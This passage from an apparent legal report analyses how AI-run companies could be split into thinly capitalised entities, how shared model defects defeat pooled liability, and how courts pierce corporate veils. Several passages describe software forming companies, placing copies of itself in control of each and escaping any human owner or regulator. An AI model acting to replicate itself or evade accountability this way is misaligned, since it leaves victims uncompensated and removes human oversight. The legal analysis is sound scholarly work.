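So far this report has treated the AI entity's assets as fixed, but an owner decides how much money to put into each company and how many companies to form. Claudio Zucca's *Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) examines what happens when forming another company costs almost nothing. According to its abstract on Legal Theory Blog, AI entities differ from ordinary small firms because an owner can cheaply split one business among many of them, and because many run on the same model and so share its defects.

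### Splitting one business into twelve

Suppose a firm with £12 million uses twelve AI agents, each running a fleet of delivery robots in a different town. As in the earlier example, each fleet has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a £10 million fire, and precautions costing £60,000 a year per fleet cut the chance to 1 per cent. The firm is strictly liable.

The firm can pay for a £10 million fire, so it has good reason to prevent one and takes precautions for all twelve fleets. Precautions for one fleet save it about £92,000 a year in expected damages. That is slightly less than the £100,000 they save society, because the firm couldn't pay in full for two fires in the same year.

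Now the owner moves each agent into its own company with £1 million. She still has £12 million in total, and the same robots use the same streets, but a fire can now cost her only £1 million. Precautions for one fleet now save her only £10,000, which is less than they cost, so she drops them all. The table also shows the results of splitting the business into fewer companies.

| Companies | Assets of each | Yearly saving from precautions for one fleet | Takes care? | Expected harm a year | Harm that victims bear |
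|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12 million | £92,000 | Yes | £1.2 million | £50,000 |
| 2 | £6 million | £54,000 | No | £2.4 million | £1.03 million |
| 4 | £3 million | £29,000 | No | £2.4 million | £1.69 million |
| 12 | £1 million | £10,000 | No | £2.4 million | £2.16 million |

Splitting the firm in two is enough to end the precautions. Zucca concludes more generally that entities with a few units each keep most of the protection from liability that single-unit entities would provide. In the example, an owner with four companies of three fleets each gets more than three-quarters of what she could gain at the victims' expense by putting each fleet in its own company.

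Zucca also argues that splitting weakens per-entity capital requirements. A law requiring £1 million for each fleet would change nothing here, because the undivided firm and the twelve companies already comply. To make the twelve companies careful, the law would have to require each to hold £6 million, or £72 million in total, whereas about £7 million would be enough to make the undivided firm careful.

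An owner who refuses to split will struggle to compete. The undivided firm spends £720,000 a year on precautions and expects to pay about £1.15 million in damages, while the twelve companies spend nothing on precautions and expect to pay £240,000. LoPucki argues in *Against Limited Liability* that limited liability in general disadvantages businesses that keep enough capital and insurance to meet their obligations.

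Ordinary companies can split too, but the cost limits how much they do it. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, give the example of a small taxi company. If it buys another cab, anyone injured by its existing cabs can claim against the new one as well, so the company has a reason to stay small. If its owner could divide the business into subsidiaries for free, that reason would disappear, because she could expand the business while keeping each company small.

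Software might create these entities itself. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes LoPucki describing Shawn Bayern's point that an algorithm with a company's rights could form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them.

### Taxis, pesticides and small firms

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes a similar structure in New York in the 1990s, when owners of large taxi fleets often divided their cabs among companies with just two or three medallions each. A medallion, the licence to run a cab, was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against it that a victim who tried to seize it would get little. Most cabs also had minimal insurance. Many victims, often bystanders, won in court but could not collect. Taxi and livery-car accidents rose by 41 per cent during the decade, though the paper does not show that this structure caused the increase.

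The same thing happened with the pesticide Kepone. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees, which bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences Products $3.8 million but never collected, because by then the company was worth $32 (Alberini and Austin, 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

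Cases like these show that some owners split their businesses, but not how many. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tried to measure this by studying diseases that workers develop long after exposure to a dangerous substance. The damages can be enormous, but a large company has years to avoid them. It can hand the dangerous stage of production to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

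Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on small-firm entry between 1967 and 1980 and found that small firms multiplied faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere. They attributed this to large corporations outsourcing risky work after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. Che and Spier put the effect at a 20 per cent increase in the number of small corporations.

Other explanations are possible. The United States created its federal workplace safety and environmental agencies around 1970, so companies may have moved some dangerous work to small firms to avoid inspectors rather than lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman also note that the study doesn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. If most were independent, they may have been new competitors. In the abstract of a 2002 reprint, Ringleb and Wiggins suggest only that divestiture "may be a significant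 problem".

Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Alberini and Austin, compared injuries from chemical spills across American states between 1987 and 1995. In states with strict liability for polluters, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with about 1.2 per cent more injuries, and the number of large plants made no difference. In states that used negligence, injuries rose with the number of large plants. One would expect this pattern if strict liability had pushed the riskiest work into small firms, but state totals cannot show whether any particular company moved its work in this way. The abstract of another version of the paper adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without becoming more numerous.

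Strict liability still seems to have done more good than harm. It looked harmful at first because states with bad spills were more likely to adopt it. Once Alberini and Austin accounted for this, they found that strict liability reduced injuries. Splitting into smaller entities appears to have weakened the effect of liability but not eliminated it.

After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 increased the oil industry's exposure to liability, Shell announced plans to hire independent contractors to transport its crude oil. But *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) reports that the industry as a whole contracted out less. Its explanation is that a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can cost the company that hired it more than the company saves by contracting out.

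Companies might also have more general reasons not to split. In *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999), Schwarcz argued that taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability usually outweigh the benefits of shielding assets from court judgments. He was responding to LoPucki, who thought computers had made such arrangements cheap enough to spread. The evidence at the time favored Schwarcz, since another law professor, James J. White, had found no sign in the data that companies were using them more.

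AI weakens some but not all of these restraints. Software can do the paperwork for a thousand companies, and an owner who splits her business doesn't have to rely on contractors who might be careless, because the same agents keep doing the work. Taxes and bad publicity would still matter to a well-known firm, but much less to an owner nobody has heard of.

### One defect, twelve accidents

In the example, a fire in one town did not make a fire in another more likely. But if all twelve agents run the same model, one defect could make them all fail in the same way.

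Suppose the model has a defect with a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 million of harm at each of the twelve companies in the same year. The expected harm is £1.2 million, the same as if each company had an unrelated 1 per cent risk of causing £10 million of harm. If the companies pooled their £12 million to pay victims, the pool would cover the harm from one unrelated failure, but only a tenth of the £120 million of harm from the shared defect.

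| | Twelve unrelated risks | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any accident in a year | 11% | 1% |
| Harm when something goes wrong | Almost always £10 million | £120 million |
| Expected harm a year | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |
| Share of expected harm the pool pays | 96% | 10% |

Pooling works for unrelated risks because the companies rarely need the money at the same time, but when they share a defect, they all need it at once. A larger pool doesn't help, because the claims grow with it. If a thousand companies each had £1 million and faced £10 million of claims, the pool would have £1 billion to meet £10 billion of claims.

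Shared defects also reduce the incentive to fix the model. Suppose more testing would cost £300,000 and halve the chance of failure to 0.5 per cent. That would reduce expected harm by £600,000. But the twelve companies can lose only £12 million between them, so the testing would reduce their own expected losses by only £60,000, and they would not pay for it even if they shared the bill.

Undoing the split restores the battery inspections but doesn't get the model fixed, because the undivided firm also has only £12 million to lose. The problem can arise even without an owner who wants to avoid liability. Thousands of unconnected founders, such as those of the Chinese one-person companies that Liu discusses on Legal Theory Blog, could easily choose the same model.

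Shared software has already failed on a large scale, in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Still, it is pessimistic to assume that all twelve companies would suffer the full harm. They may use the model for different tasks, and if the first accident reveals the defect, the others can switch their agents off. If only three accidents happened before they did so, the harm would be £30 million, and the pool would pay 40 per cent of it. The full harm is more likely when an attacker exploits the defect everywhere at once, or when trading agents all react to the same event.

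### The comparison with securitisation

Deployers can supervise a model and limit what it does, but usually only the developer can repair it. So the developer's incentive matters most, but Zucca says that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm that defects in their models cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation.

In a securitisation, a lender sells its loans to a separate company, which raises the money to buy them by selling securities to investors. The borrowers' repayments then go to the investors. Once the lender has sold a loan, it no longer loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay. Investors with senior claims get paid first, and lose money only after investors with junior claims have lost theirs.

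In Zucca's comparison, the developer is the lender and the victims hold the senior claims. If the shared defect causes £120 million of harm, the deployers lose the first £12 million and the victims bear the other £108 million. Unlike accident victims, an investor can study the loans and ask for a higher return, or refuse to buy.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU and the United States required sellers in most securitisations to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. A developer who bore 5 per cent of the harm would gain only £30,000 from the £300,000 of testing. It would have to bear half the harm for that testing to be worthwhile, and almost all of it to justify an equally effective fix that cost £590,000. Zucca notes that the 5 per cent rule serves a different purpose, so he uses it only to show how far existing practice is from what AI would need.

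He argues that how much the developer should bear depends on whether others can observe its safety work. It must bear the full harm if they can't, and should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay if they can. Prices probably explain the difference. Deployers who can see that the developer has tested the model should be willing to pay up to £60,000 more for it, because the testing saves them that much. Making the developer liable for the other £108 million adds £540,000 to its reward for testing, for a total of £600,000, which is what the testing is worth to society. Deployers who can't see the testing won't pay extra for it.

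The comparison leaves out a developer's reputation. A lender that has sold a bad loan has already been paid, but a developer whose model causes twelve disasters will probably lose customers. That gives a leading developer a reason to test its model more than its legal liability alone would justify. The reason is weaker for a developer that offers its model as a free download.

### Capital rules and Zucca's three conditions

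A government might respond by requiring AI entities to hold more capital. An obvious model is EU insurance regulation, which requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5 per cent probability. Zucca warns that such a rule can give entities almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

Suppose the shared defect has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing harm each year. The twelve companies would need no capital to cover it in 99.6 per cent of years, so the rule would require none. Removing the defect would save society an average of £480,000 a year. It would save the companies £48,000 a year between them if each held £1 million anyway, and nothing if they held only what the rule required. The rule is reasonable for insurers, whose customers mainly need them to stay solvent, but it was not designed to make anyone prevent a disaster.

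Zucca doesn't conclude that AI entities should never have limited liability. He thinks it could be compatible with efficient care under three conditions:

1. The law adds together the liabilities of all entities under common control.
2. Developers must pay when a flaw in one of their models does harm, and must keep enough capital to do so.
3. Governments judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep entities solvent.

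This would give Milei much of what he wants, since passive investors could still limit their losses, but it would cost developers a great deal.

The first condition would make the owner of the twelve delivery companies careful again, provided a court could tell that she controlled them all. Markovic compares Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of self-copying companies to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker operates many fake identities on a network. The two researchers have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal person with human owners, the "A-corp". Even if agents split, copied themselves and vanished, their actions would count as those of one lasting A-corp, which would give victims a stable defendant. But an owner could still form twelve A-corps, so the law would have to add up their liabilities too.

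The second condition is the most important for shared defects, and probably the hardest to meet. Harm from one popular model could exceed even a rich developer's assets, and a developer that gives its model away has no revenue from deployers to set aside as capital.

### What evidence would settle it

Company registers could show whether owners split AI businesses into many companies. Argentina's rules on company names and ultimate owners would help if they become law. Researchers could then count how many automated companies each owner has and compare the counts with those for ordinary firms of the same size in the same trade. If the number per owner jumped after a court or legislature increased liability, and the new companies held little money, that would be better evidence of splitting than Ringleb and Wiggins had.

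To help identify shared defects, accident reports would need to record which model and version an agent was running. If accidents cluster by model, with many deployers suffering the same failure within days, Zucca is right that pooling will fail. If accidents mostly depend on how each deployer set up and supervised its agents, ordinary insurance could cover much of the risk, and the developer's share of the liability would matter less.

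## Can courts reach the people behind the entity?

The owner who splits her delivery business into twelve companies still has £12 million, with £1 million in each company. If one company's robots cause a £10 million fire, the neighbours have a claim against that company, but it has only £1 million. Company law makes it hard for them to reach the £11 million in the other companies or the owner's personal assets, such as her house.

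### A boot manufacturer and his company

In 1892 Aron Salomon, an English leather merchant and boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company he had just formed. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife, his daughter and four sons took one share each, and he held the other 20,001. The company paid part of the price in £10,000 of debentures, which are secured debts that a company must repay before its ordinary debts. Salomon used them to borrow £5,000 from Edmund Broderip.

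Strikes then hit the boot trade, and the company failed within about a year. After Broderip was repaid, about £1,055 remained. Salomon claimed it as owner of the debentures, which left nothing for the ordinary creditors, who were owed £7,733. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name. Two courts agreed that he should cover its debts.

The House of Lords reversed the lower courts in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, reported in 1897. Lord Halsbury reasoned that the Companies Act required seven shareholders with at least one share each, and this company had seven. He held that the founders' motives were "absolutely irrelevant" and that a judge had "no right to add to the requirements of the statute". The business and its debts therefore belonged to the company.

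Salomon's lawyers pointed out that the creditors could have looked up who held the shares and debentures before giving the company credit. That is a fair answer to a leather supplier, who could have refused credit, but limited liability also applies to neighbours who lose their homes in a fire the company causes and who never chose to deal with it.

### Ten taxi companies

American courts start from the same rule, but they sometimes disregard limited liability and make the owners pay, which is called veil piercing. The best-known attempt by an accident victim involved a business much like the twelve delivery companies. William Carlton and two others organised ten New York corporations. Each had two mortgaged taxis, and each taxi had the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance. John Walkovszky said that a taxi owned by one of the corporations, Seon Cab Corporation, had run him down.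 Seon could not pay for his injuries, so he also sued the other nine corporations and their shareholders.

In 1966 New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Stanley Fuld wrote for the majority that a shareholder is liable only if he really carries on the business as an individual, for example by moving his own money in and out of the company whenever it suits him. Walkovszky had shown only that Carlton had split up a fleet and put little money into each part, which the law allowed. Fuld added that the legislature could raise the $10,000 insurance minimum if it was too low.

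Each company owned valuable taxi medallions, but a victim could hardly collect from them. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability* (Lenz and Newman, 1967) explained that anyone who bought a medallion had to take on the seller's debts. A bankruptcy trustee would therefore want to abandon the medallion, and it would go back to the company. Seon could use bankruptcy to shed its debt to Walkovszky and still keep its medallions.

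Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, wrote that the owners had deliberately kept the companies poor and continually drained out the income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. In his view, the insurance minimum existed to get victims something from owners who couldn't afford more, not to protect owners who could. He would have made shareholders pay if they took part in running such a business and its capital could not meet liabilities "certain to arise in the ordinary course" of its work. He would have spared those whose company could not afford more insurance, or had started with enough money and lost it.

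Under Keating's rule, the owner's liability would depend on whether the court looked at one delivery company or at her whole business. Without precautions, each fleet causes a fire about once in fifty years, which a court might not call certain, but the twelve fleets together cause one about every four years.

Walkovszky rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton and his partners ran the fleet as individuals. In the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of the five judges let the new complaint proceed, while the fifth thought it contained conclusions and no new facts. New York also raised its insurance minimum. But the court had left the structure lawful, and fleet owners were still dividing their cabs among tiny companies in the 1990s, as Che and Spier described.

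### How often piercing works

The tests vary from state to state. Huelskamp and Ao, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil a Case Study and Best Practices Checklist*, summarise the usual one in two parts. The owners must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no independent existence, and they must have used it for fraud or another improper purpose that caused harm. Courts look for too little capital, neglected formalities such as meetings and minutes, and company money mixed with the owners'.

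California courts have been more generous to victims than New York's. In a 1961 case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with hardly any assets, the California Supreme Court said that owners are liable when they "provide inadequate capitalization and actively participate in the conduct of corporate affairs". English law makes owners much harder to reach. Since a 2013 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have pierced the veil only when someone uses a company to escape a duty he already has, which doesn't cover an owner who forms her companies before anyone gets hurt.

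When American courts reach the question, claimants win surprisingly often. Thompson's 1991 study *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, which started this line of research, covered about 1,600 decisions up to 1985. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 40 per cent of them, according to FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*.

Thompson's other main finding was that courts pierced the veil less often for injury claims than for contract claims. This is the wrong way round if the aim is to help those who could not protect themselves. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) found the reverse after counting fraud claims separately, because fraud can arise in either kind of case and distort the comparison. On that count, claimants won about 53 per cent of injury cases and 46 per cent of contract cases. *Piercing the Corporate Veil by Tort Creditors* suggests this could be because courts mostly use the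 same test for both groups but weigh the factors differently when the claimant is an accident victim.

Thompson and Oh both found that an individual shareholder is more likely to have to pay than a parent company. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), which added a random sample of 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014, found that small companies are also more exposed to piercing than large ones, and found no significant long-term decline in piercing. So a founder who runs a company alone with AI agents is a fairly promising target for a lawsuit, while a large corporation with an AI-run subsidiary is harder to reach, though it has more money.

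The 53 per cent success rate leaves out victims who never sued because the company had no assets, and those who settled, so it doesn't show how many victims get paid. In *Disputing Limited Liability* (2010), Boyd and Hoffman tried to get a more accurate picture by starting from complaints filed in federal trial courts. They found that claimants often won motions that did not end the case. Winning such a motion can lead to a settlement, but the size of the settlement still depends on what the owner has.

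Why claimants win matters more for AI than how often they win. In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh used a language model and other software to classify 16,202 more opinions. They report in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that low capital and neglected formalities also count, but that how the facts combine matters more than any single factor.

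An AI-run company could easily avoid most of these problems. Software can record every decision and keep every account separate at almost no cost, so the company wouldn't have the sloppy records that lead courts to hold many small-business owners liable. A cyclist hit by a robot hasn't relied on anything the company told her, so she can't claim it deceived her. That leaves siphoning and low capital as grounds for reaching the owners, and in New York low capital isn't enough by itself.

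### Suing the sister companies

Walkovszky's claims against the nine other taxi companies survived the 1966 ruling. Judge Fuld accepted that a victim might hold a whole enterprise responsible for its driver, even if the shareholders' own money was out of reach. In the 1930s, a New York court had similarly made a management company pay for harm caused by a driver employed by one of the four cab companies it controlled. Carlton had no management company, because he and his partners managed everything themselves as officers of each corporation. Lenz and Newman thought courts should treat small companies with the same owners and the same type of business as one, even without a management company.

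Pooling the companies' assets would have brought Walkovszky little except a claim on eighteen more mortgaged cabs. It would help the delivery robots' neighbours much more, because the twelve companies have £12 million between them, enough to pay for a £10 million fire in full without touching the owner's house. The owner would also have good reason to reinstate the battery inspections.

Courts differ on whether to treat sister companies as a single business, so that a victim of one can claim against them all. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 2008 to do this merely because companies shared names, offices and staff. The approach also fails if the sister companies hold too little money. If an owner takes out the profits every year and leaves £50,000 in each of twelve companies, the people harmed would have £600,000 to share.

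### A parent's own duty of care

A victim can avoid the corporate veil by arguing that the parent company was itself careless. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that waste from a copper mine had poisoned their water. They sued both the Zambian subsidiary that ran the mine and its London parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta go ahead. It held that a parent may owe a duty of care to its subsidiary's neighbours if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. Vedanta's published descriptions of its oversight of environmental standards at the mine helped the villagers' case.

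The same court applied this reasoning in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), a claim by people in the Niger Delta over leaks from a Nigerian subsidiary's pipelines. It added that a parent's formal power over a subsidiary matters less than how much the parent actually took part in managing the activity. In both cases, the court decided only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

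This is a promising route against a company that puts its AI agents into a subsidiary. A parent that writes the agents' instructions, sets their spending limits and receives an alert when something goes wrong is deeply involved in their work. But a parent that does none of this is harder to sue, so the rule gives a parent worried about liability a reason to supervise less. American pollution law after *Bestfoods* has the same weakness. A court could counter it by holding that letting an agent run unsupervised is itself careless.

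### Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary

A rich company can also try to move liabilities into a new entity after the harm is done. By 2021 Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. That October it used a Texas law to divide its consumer business into two companies. One kept the products, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later. The filing put the lawsuits on hold, including those against Johnson & Johnson itself.

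Johnson & Johnson and the consumer business had promised to fund LTL up to a limit of at least $61.5 billion. Bankruptcy was attractive mainly because it could take the claims away from juries and settle them all at once. But in January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because bankruptcy is meant for companies in financial distress, and the promised funding meant that LTL was not in distress.

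LTL filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the first case formally ended, with a weaker funding promise. A judge dismissed that case because LTL was still not in immediate financial distress. In 2024 Johnson & Johnson tried again through another subsidiary, Red River Talc, offering about $8 billion. A Texas judge rejected the plan in March 2025. He found serious faults in how claimants had voted on it, and objected that it would release Johnson & Johnson from claims by people who had not agreed. The company said it would go back to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

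The talc cases show that courts will stop even a well-advised company from escaping existing claims, but they are less reassuring about AI entities. LTL failed the test for bankruptcy because it had too much financial backing, and an AI-run company with £50,000 would pass. If Johnson & Johnson had given LTL nothing, the claimants could have challenged the split as a transfer meant to defeat creditors. Somebody hurt years after a company was set up would find that argument much harder to make.

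### Companies without owners

So far there has always been an owner to pursue. Shawn Bayern's technique for creating a memberless company removes her. Most American statutes say that a limited liability company with no members must dissolve after a short time, 90 days under one widely used model law. Bayern's way around this, which LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, quotes and examines, uses two companies:

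1. A founder sets up companies A and B. Each has an operating agreement that puts a piece of software in control.
2. She makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. She withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, so neither has to dissolve, and no human owns either of them. In Bayern's example, such a company might run vending machines, using software that pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock them.

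LoPucki doubts Bayern's claim that New York's statute and the model law allow companies with no members, citing the lawyer Matthew Scherer's argument that they could exist only briefly. But LoPucki thinks the circular pair works and would also work with ordinary corporations. To test this, he formed a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document gave it no board of directors and assigned its management to another company. Delaware issued the charter, which is evidence that the paperwork is possible, but accepting a filing doesn't settle its legal effect.

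LoPucki also describes how a founder could disappear. The founder would set up the pair through a third company, have that company give up any claim to them, and then dissolve it. This would leave nobody with a right to the shares or liable for failing to supervise the software afterwards.

A judge might refuse to accept two companies that own only each other. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) replies that courts would need a better reason than unfamiliarity or a fear of robots taking over. Lord Halsbury's reasoning in *Salomon* supports Bayern. If six relatives with one share each are real shareholders because the statute requires nothing more, then company A is a real member of company B. An American court could read the statute less literally and decide that its drafters wanted somebody to be in charge. Even then, it might only order the company to dissolve, which wouldn't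 make the departed founder pay.

Bayern sees little extra danger in a company run by software with no human owner, because an owner can already let software make every decision, and removing her gives it no new powers. LoPucki disagrees, partly because the police can arrest an owner and her friends can shame her. He also expects such companies to do best in crime, where it helps that there is no person to arrest.

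LoPucki's point about copying matters to victims. If one person controls ten companies, a court has a reason to treat them as one. LoPucki thinks that reason disappears when a program forms ten companies and puts a copy of itself in charge of each. A court could answer that ten copies of the same program are a very clear case of common control, but no owner would link the companies on paper, and someone would have to prove the connection.

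Proving who is behind an entity would be difficult because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask companies who controlled them. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States. A state with strict rules can't solve this alone, since a company can register wherever the rules are loosest and do business almost anywhere. In the mid-2000s, Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from registering companies, so it had a good reason not to drive them away.

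Some legal systems do hold the founder liable. LoPucki cites a German rule that if shareholders knowingly, or with gross negligence, let someone legally barred from being a director manage the company, they must compensate it for the resulting damage. If software counts as barred, a German founder who puts it in charge would be liable to the company for the damage that results.

### Software-run groups that never became companies

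Courts have found it much easier to reach the people behind DAOs that did not register as companies. In 2021 the company behind bZx, a blockchain lending service, handed it over to a DAO whose token holders could vote on how to run it. A few months later, in November, a hacker tricked a developer working on the service and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost about $1.7 million sued the DAO, its founders and some of its investors. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California held that the token holders could plausibly be partners, and so personally liable for the DAO's debts, because they had voting rights and might share in its profits.

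By then the group had renamed itself Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, had sued it for running an unregistered trading business. The regulator alleged that the founders had moved to a DAO partly to put the service beyond regulators' reach. It had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this and decided that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the court fined the group $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. The founders had already settled for $250,000.

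The regulator counted as members only those token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, arguing that this would punish people for taking part. Parent companies raise a similar problem, since in both cases owners are safest when they stay uninvolved in what they own. In 2024 another Californian judge went further and let a claim proceed against large investment firms as alleged partners in Lido DAO, which had argued that it was not a legal entity.

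In these cases people were exposed to personal liability because they had not formed a company. If the token holders of bZx had registered it as a company in Wyoming, the hacking victims would have had a clearly identified defendant and, most likely, no claim on anyone's personal savings. The partnership argument also fails for an agent that runs on its own, with no token holders and no one sharing its profits, because there are no partners to sue.

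### Who controls an AI entity, and who took the money?

Suppose a founder puts £100,000 into a memberless company that runs delivery robots, and then withdraws. The company makes £200,000 a year before it pays for its software. After four years it causes a £10 million fire.

A court would ask whether the person behind the entity had really given up control. LoPucki counts software as being in control only if no human can still modify it, which is a good practical test. Anyone who can push an update, holds the passwords or decides whether to keep paying for the servers has control, regardless of the operating agreement. That person doesn't need to own shares. In 1997 a federal appeals court in New York held that a programmer with no shares could count as the "equitable owner" of a company because he ran it, took most of its income and had an option to buy all its stock. The court still required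 proof that he had used this control to commit a wrong.

If she did give up control of the company, the victims should trace where its money went. Say the operating agreement requires the company to pay £180,000 a year to another of her businesses for software worth £30,000. The extra £150,000 a year is siphoning disguised as a software fee. Even without piercing the corporate veil, a court may be able to order her business to return the extra money, although American states commonly limit such claims to about four years of payments.

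| What the founder did | Left in the company | Recoverable from her side | Most that victims get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let go and took nothing (the company paid £30,000 a year for software) | £780,000 | Nothing | £780,000 |
| Let go but overcharged for software | £180,000 | £600,000 | £780,000 |
| Overcharged and kept control | £180,000 | All she owns, if the court pierces | £10 million, if she has it |

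The first founder has done nothing that would meet any of the usual tests. She took no money and misled nobody, and the company's records are probably perfect. She is liable only if she was careless herself, for example by releasing robots she knew were unsafe. Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims about their own wrongs. The victims may also have a claim against whoever made the model. Otherwise they share £780,000, which is less than a tenth of their loss. The victims of the company that overpaid for its software could get the same amount only if a court made the founder's other business return the £600,000.

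Keeping human owners would make the company easier to trace but not necessarily richer. Arbel (2026) proposes an A-corp that would tie an AI system's actions to a human owner and own the resources its AI systems need, including computing power. Those systems would then have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, so the A-corp should remain a stable defendant. Victims would benefit more immediately because a court can sell computers the A-corp owns, though not ones it rents. But an A-corp's owner would be behind the same corporate veil as Carlton unless the law also required enough capital or insurance.

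### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could follow every complaint filed against small AI-run companies, as Boyd and Hoffman did for ordinary ones, and record what the victim finally collected as well as who won. If injury victims recover about as much from the owners of AI-run companies as from the owners of similar human-run ones, existing law is adequate. If judges keep refusing to pierce the corporate veil because the records are in order and nobody siphoned money, legislatures will have to change the capital or insurance rules, as Judge Fuld suggested.

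Settling the argument over memberless companies would take a test case in which someone sues a circular pair of companies. The court would have to decide whether the pair legally exists and, if so, whether anyone else must pay its debts. Even before then, a register of who can modify each company's software would help by showing how many founders have actually given up control.

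## Would developers and deployers still be liable?

Victims who can't recover money from the founder of an AI entity may still have a claim against the firm that built its model or the business that deployed it. Personhood could preserve those claims and add the AI entity as another defendant, or it could make the entity liable in place of those firms. In the earlier delivery example, adding a poor entity as a defendant didn't increase the neighbours' losses, but substituting it for a richer firm made them nine times larger.

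*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) points out that a legislature can decide who pays without deciding who is a person. But personhood would remove a premise that some current law relies on. According to Freshfields' summary, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so the law has to divide responsibility among those who can be.

### How an AI person could replace other defendants

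Liability depends partly on causation. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs somebody, the shop is not normally liable, because the buyer's free choice breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the injury. English law currently treats an AI agent less like the buyer and more like a toaster that catches fire, which makes no choice that could break the chain. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It thinks they are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse.

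If the AI were a legal person, its developer could argue that the AI itself was the wrongdoer. That argument would not always work, because someone who is supposed to control another person can be liable for failing to do so. In 1970, for example, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for damage to a yacht by young offenders who had escaped from an island camp while their guards were in bed. But the victim would have to prove that the developer had a duty to control the AI and breached that duty.

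The developer might also argue that it no longer makes a product. If the law said that nobody could own an AI system, its developer could claim to have trained a person, as a medical school trains a surgeon. The school isn't liable when the surgeon makes a mistake. But personhood wouldn't automatically end the developer's liability. American courts treat a ship as a wrongdoer in its own right, and people can still sue its builder for defects. A legislature that wanted the same result for AI would be wise to say so in the statute.

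Finally, a statute could channel all claims to the AI entity. Under international conventions on nuclear accidents, victims already claim against the plant's operator rather than the company that designed the reactor. The operator is strictly liable and must have insurance or other funds to pay. Channelling claims to an AI entity without requiring such funds would shield developers, as the conventions shield reactor designers, but would not ensure that victims are paid.

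A rich deployer doesn't need any of these changes, because it can already hand the work to a company with few assets. The developer's liability then matters more, because the developer may be the only party with money that an injured person can sue.

### The European rules

The strongest barrier to replacing developers' liability with an AI system's own is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which supersedes a 1985 product liability law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it online, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, but it applies only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

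Suppose a delivery robot built in China, running an American company's model, hits a cyclist in Rotterdam. She could claim against several businesses:

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | The robot or its software was defective |
| Model developer | Its model was the defective component |
| Importer, or the maker's representative in the EU | The maker is outside the EU |
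| Warehousing and dispatch firm | The maker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | She asks who supplied the robot and it can't name anyone suitable within a month |
| Firm that substantially modified the robot | It then sold the robot or put it into service |

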